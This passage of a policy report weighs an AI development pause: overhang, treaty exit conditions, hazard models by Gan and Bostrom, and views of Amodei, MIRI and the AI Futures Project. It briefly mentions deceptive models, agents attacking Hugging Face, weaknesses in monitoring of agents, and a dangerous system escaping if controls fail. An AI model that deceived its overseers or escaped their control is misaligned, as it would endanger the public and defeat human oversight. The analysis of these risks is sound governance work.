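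*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would also reduce investment, chip production and the number of people entering the field, so developers would face shortages when it ended. This argument is convincing for a halt that shrinks the industry but weaker for a cap on training alone, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers and could switch them to training when the cap ended.

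Another reply is historical. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for technologies that stalled and then leapt back to their old trend, and finds none. The closest case in the discussion of the post is land speed records, where a partial jump did not last. The comparison may not carry over to AI, though. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that other technologies may have stalled because people stopped researching them, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

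The parties could also avoid a jump if their treaty raised the ceiling on training compute in steps at the end of the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers it plausible but far from inevitable that a ceiling would disappear suddenly, whether because it expired, someone met its condition or a government repealed it. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP at the old pace of fourfold a year would take five years, with time to test each generation. The parties would have to keep enforcing limits after agreeing that development can resume, when each has the most to gain by skipping a step.

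PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt, proposes in *Mitigating pause failures* that the pause also cover improvements in computing hardware. If the agreement limited chip production too, it would both shrink the overhang and lengthen the response window in Gan's model. It would also deprive people of chips for uses unrelated to frontier AI, so limiting the number of AI chips seems a better start than banning improvements to them.

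### What would end the pause?

Finke's paper of July 2026 distinguishes a condition for relaxing an agreement by raising its compute limit from a condition for ending the agreement. He found neither kind of condition in the arms control and environmental treaties he reviewed. They have no test for deciding that the danger is over, and mainly specify how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

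He gives most weight to whether a condition tracks the real danger, then to how much freedom it leaves governments, then to how easily everyone can verify it, and least to whether it has worked in earlier treaties. The conditions that are easiest to verify tend to track the danger poorly.

| Condition | Accuracy | Freedom left to governments | Ease of verification | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
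| None; the parties end it by consent | Medium | Low | High | It may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | Developers can prepare to race on that date |
| Withdrawal after an extraordinary event | Low | High | Low | Countries may dispute whether the event justifies leaving |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Calm under restrictions says little about stronger models; someone could stage an incident to prolong the pause |
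| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | It needs unprecedented cooperation |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody has agreed what is enough |
| A test that the parties write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | They may never agree on one |

Progress in safety is the most important condition for ending a pause and the hardest to define. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a closely monitored global project. A committee could argue for decades about whether the field had met those terms.

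A more exact test can be too easy to pass. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that required only the first result would have lifted its limits too early. Companies that stand to profit from a restart would also work hard to pass whatever test the treaty named.

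Finke therefore recommends imposing the restrictions first and choosing the test later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree to them. The precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone problem before agreeing on any cuts. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss, Finke wants the limits in place from the first day.

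If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. An extension needs their consent, so a country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the limits lapse. Finke mentions one safeguard, letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase. If the limits instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift them, one country could hold back all the others permanently.

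Restarting too early could be impossible to undo, while an unnecessary extra year would mostly delay the benefits of AI, although people who die waiting for a treatment would lose them entirely. Limits that continue by default therefore seem safer, provided that countries can withdraw with notice. That right would keep the pause from becoming permanent against a government's will, but the agreement would probably end if either leading power left.

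Five years is also a long time to wait for the first decision. If methods improved threefold a year, a fixed limit would be 243 times looser by then, without anyone voting to relax it. Yearly reviews could lower the limit as methods improved, or raise it a step when the evidence on safety justified it. Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short to solve alignment. If they are right, governments would have to use the first year or two to limit chips and make inspections cheaper, before the response window in Gan's example became too short.

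## How much of the existential risk would coordination remove?

Even if everyone kept an agreement, it would remove only part of the existential risk. The economist Li Gan distinguishes step hazard, the danger of building a stronger AI system whose behaviour nobody yet knows, from state hazard, the danger that builds up month after month while a system is in use. A pause in training removes step hazard for as long as it lasts, but state hazard continues because people go on using the systems that already exist.

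### What coordination does about each route to catastrophe

Coordination can reduce the risk of loss of control more than it can reduce other existential risks. A halt stops developers from building a system that could defeat human oversight, even if nobody understands how such a system would behave. Milder measures make the systems that developers do build less dangerous. If one company reports that a training method produced a deceptive model, others can avoid the method, and agreed safeguards limit what a misaligned model can reach. But secret projects and models already in use would remain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an existing model, so banning new training runs the day before would not have prevented the attack.

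Coordination can reduce misuse mainly by closing gaps between companies' safeguards. If five companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon and four of them block such requests, an attacker will use the fifth. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance argues that the ability to monitor and restrict frontier development would also reduce the risk from terrorism. This is plausible for future models, but a halt to development would not affect model weights that people have already downloaded. Governments could use the time a halt provides to prepare defences, such as faster vaccine production and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but they could also start on these without any agreement about AI.

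A joint limit on training makes it harder for a small group to seize power by getting far ahead in secret. Inspectors looking for hidden training runs might find a group that was building a system for its own use, and embedded evaluators might notice that a model obeyed one executive instead of the company. However, an agreement between states would not necessarily restrain what a government does to its own citizens. During a pause, it could still use existing models to search private messages for signs of dissent. The body that enforced the limits might also abuse its power. Coordination is therefore better at preventing a decisive lead than at stopping people who already hold power from using AI to keep it.

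Coordination on safety does the least to prevent the gradual loss of human influence, because that loss can happen without any AI system misbehaving. A model could pass every safety test and still replace most of its users' employees. A pause would give legislatures time to respond, for example by reserving certain decisions for people, but they might not use that time.

Some forms of pacing could even speed up the replacement of workers by AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests making companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave less for building stronger models. Customers would then get more AI at lower prices, and employers would have more reason to use it instead of staff. A government that adopted this rule to prevent an AI takeover would need separate policies on jobs and political power.

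### A model of the risk of losing control

Gan's model covers only loss of control and similar failures of AI systems. It follows AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur if none had happened yet, is

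hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard at a given capability, k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards. If capability stops increasing, the second term in the brackets becomes zero and the first stays the same, but the overall hazard still falls as researchers add to S.

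The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.39.

The 75% comes from an example in which the AI Futures Project supposes that development at full speed takes 18 months. Outside assessors then estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it. The example supposes that this lowers the probability of an AI takeover to about 40%, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 63% less than without the cap. Divided among three companies over 18 months, that hazard is just under 1% a month each, close to the cap set in the example.

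*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also reports a milder case, in which full-speed development carries a 25% risk and the same regime lowers it to 10%. The cumulative hazard falls from 0.29 to 0.11, again by 63%. Gan chose the 10% to keep the proportion the same, so the second case does not confirm the first.

Gan treats the regime as a one-year pause at the start of the period and calculates that, to fit these figures, a year of safety research must add 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. That leaves 0.49 of the original 1.39, and systems in use during the pause add another 0.02. The same formula gives the results of other pauses.

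| Pause at the start of the period | If full speed carries a 75% risk | If full speed carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
| One year | 40% | 10% |
| Two years | 18% | 4% |
| One year, with safety research half as productive | 57% | 16% |
| One year, with safety research that achieves nothing | 76% | 25% |

All these figures rest on assumptions. The AI Futures Project gave its numbers "for the sake of example", and nobody has measured any of the hazards. The model isn't evidence that a year of safety research removes most of the danger, because Gan chose the research's productivity to produce that result. The model is useful for showing how the value of a delay changes if the research is less productive.

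### What is the extra time worth?

Restraint mainly provides time, so its value depends on how people use that time. In the two-country version of the model, suppose the leader pauses for 12 months while its rival keeps racing. If the leader moves the freed chips to safety research, the chance of a catastrophe worldwide falls from 80% to 29%, according to Gan. If it instead uses all its chips to serve customers, the chance falls only to 71%.

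Companies earn more from customers than from safety research, so a pause alone may not produce much safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on safety research and to publish the results. It doubts that regulators could reliably tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but a company gains little by passing off such work as safety research if its rivals can read the results. However, companies might keep their newest methods out of any experiment they had to publish, and the research would then reveal less about their most dangerous models.

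Under the table's assumptions, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would reduce a 75% risk to between 40% and 18%, or a 25% risk to between 10% and 4%. He is optimistic because he thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, accepts this as a reason for hope but points out that it doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on.

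That missing number matters if a government promises both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's example, without any safety knowledge, the risk from the most capable model would be 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times, which would take about 17 months with every chip used for safety research. The government has 30 months, 18 for full-speed development and 12 for the delay, so safety research must be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is only half as productive, the government will have to break one of its promises.

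A delay might at least deprive customers of less than one would expect. A growing stock of chips makes cheating easier during a pause, but it also leaves more chips for safety research or customers afterwards. If the number of chips doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late has four times as many, so it can follow its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. Under one such plan, with safety research just productive enough for both promises to be kept, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

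### Does safety research need stronger models?

A pause would be worth little if researchers needed a stronger model to learn anything more. Amodei thinks this was the situation in 2023, and he compares studying the alignment of that year's models to doing psychology experiments on bacteria.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress fastest after developers have built the system they are worried about. They could then test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment.

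Two examples show that people can learn useful things about AI safety without a stronger model. The coin-collecting agent that showed how training can produce the wrong goal was far weaker than any chatbot of 2023, and outside evaluators needed only three weeks to find new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. However, finding a flaw is easier than fixing it, and a method that controls today's models may fail on a stronger one.

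Amodei's argument also gives some reason to think a pause would be useful now. If current models are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could go a year or two without new models and still have work to do. His point about 2023 therefore does little to support his present view that a pause is undesirable. It would be more relevant to a long halt, in which researchers might have solved most of the problems they can find by studying today's models.

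Waiting for a stronger model before slowing down could be disastrous if companies then kept using their newest models as before. Gan's inputs imply that systems in use add about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard in the first month of the period but about 0.6 a month by the end. At the later rate, the chance of catastrophe in a single month would be about 45%, even if nobody built anything stronger.

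The AI Futures Project and Bostrom could reply that developers would keep such a model under tight control while they studied it. The AI Futures Project's preferred regime would reward a company for withdrawing a model that showed signs of misalignment. Their reply is good as long as the controls hold. If the controls failed, a late pause would give a dangerous system its best chance to escape, even though it would also be the best time for researchers to study the system.

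### When only some developers slow down

Gan's simulations show how much one country's safety rules can raise or lower the global risk while another country keeps racing. The follower races in every row of the table except the last. The middle column assumes that the first country to surpass human scientists ends the danger everywhere, for example by using its AI to defend against the other country's. The right-hand column assumes that the danger continues until both countries have finished.

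| What the leading country does | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
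| Pauses for 24 months together with the follower, with safety research in both countries | 7% | 79% |

If we ignore the follower, a cap on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65%. But the cap also allows the follower, which learns about safety only half as fast, to almost catch up near the end, and the chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13% to 47%. Limiting the share of compute used for research works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

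The finding that some rules increase the global risk depends on the assumption in the middle column. If the danger continues until both countries finish, as in the right-hand column, a cap on the leader makes almost no difference, because the follower would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Even a joint two-year pause would leave a 79% risk, so the follower would need better safety methods as well as more time. For instance, if the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would be 47% instead of 94%.

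The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about one country acting alone. It argues that American limits would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. Gan's model already includes this effect, and two of the six policies in the table still fail. Sharing safety methods with a rival could therefore do more good than keeping them secret, as long as the methods don't also make the rival's models more capable.

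Coordination among companies in one country has a similar limit. In Gan's model of three racing labs, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk. A common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interests would lengthen development to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, would leave the risk at about 54%. If one lab slows down on its own, the others also slow down, but by less.

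These results suggest that a rule on speed can do much more than a rule on safety spending, but only if it applies to every lab. The three-lab model has no foreign competitor, however. When Gan adds one, a rule that slows domestic labs to a similar pace lets the foreign country overtake them after about 14 months. Coordination among companies therefore has a large benefit only if foreign developers slow down too.

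### The cost of delay

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence, which might cure most fatal diseases, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might keep their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

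(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below about 97%.

The 97% threshold comes from comparing launching a superintelligence now with never launching one, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable if a short delay could reduce it. The threshold also depends on a very optimistic view of medicine. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

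Governments are more likely to have to decide whether to wait another year. On Bostrom's figures, an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting raises life expectancy only if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points or more. In the AI Futures Project's example, a one-year delay that cut the risk from 75% to 40% would raise life expectancy from 350 years to about 820. Bostrom's method therefore strongly supports the delay if safety research is as productive as the example assumes.

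In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full release. The ideal pause is longest when safety research makes slow but worthwhile progress. If research is very fast, a short pause is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting has little benefit. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example if AI systems just short of the limit helped more people make biological weapons in the meantime.

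People who are old, seriously ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, nevertheless calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65. "Accelerationism" is not quite a fair label, since Bostrom recommends a pause in many cases, though in some of these he also recommends speeding up the earlier stages.

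A more basic limitation is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that for future work. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In 2003, Bostrom showed that if those generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing* therefore gives a good account of what the living would lose from a delay, but it can't settle how much existential risk humanity should accept.

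### Four views on whether coordination is enough

By Bostrom's figures, a year's delay lowers the life expectancy of people alive today if the probability of catastrophe is below about 2.4%, even if the delay removes the risk completely. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can therefore oppose the delay out of concern for those people. But the argument fails at the 5% or 10% that the typical AI researcher gives in surveys, if the delay would remove enough of the risk. It is also much weaker for anyone who cares about future generations. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

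Amodei thinks pacing is enough, because careful developers can keep the risk low. In his November essay, he adds that these developers' AI systems can help defend against careless or malicious uses of AI. Slower progress would give companies time to improve their methods while people still got new medicines and other benefits. This argument is strong if safety research keeps up and regulators stop unsafe models.

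A year or two may not be enough, though. In Gan's 75% case, a two-year pause still leaves an 18% risk, far above the "very small" risk Amodei thinks possible. In the model of the three labs, reducing the risk to 4% takes more than four extra years. Amodei could reasonably reject the 75% starting point, and his plan would also require better safeguards. But whether pacing is enough then depends on the initial risk and on how productive safety research is, and both are unknown.

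Coordination can reduce the risk even if researchers don't solve alignment. Others accept that coordination is necessary but consider it useless without a solution, and Gan's equation supports part of this view. If S never rises, a temporary pause only postpones the danger of building stronger systems and adds months in which existing ones can cause harm. But partial progress also helps. In the one-year example, researchers remove 63% of the hazard without solving alignment. Time can also help people prepare for misuse and strengthen their institutions, which doesn't depend on alignment. And a halt could prevent the main danger without a solution for as long as everyone kept to it.

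People who believe that only a halt is safe see coordination as nearly the whole solution. Their best argument is that people might get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. If current methods would fail, a slower race would only delay the disaster, and no regulator could correct the mistake afterwards. A halt doesn't require anyone to predict how a superintelligence would behave. In the two-country model, a joint pause of 36 months reduces the risk from 80% to 2.3%, but only if both countries comply and the first to finish ends the danger for everyone.

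Such a halt would still leave people exposed to misuse of existing models and to a gradual loss of influence, and it might have to last for decades. These are good reasons to doubt that a halt would be a complete solution, but they don't show that building a superintelligence sooner would be safer.

MIRI wants governments to start building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere, even if they haven't agreed that a halt is necessary. Amodei could support much of this work too, because enforcing a slower pace would require many of the same inspections.
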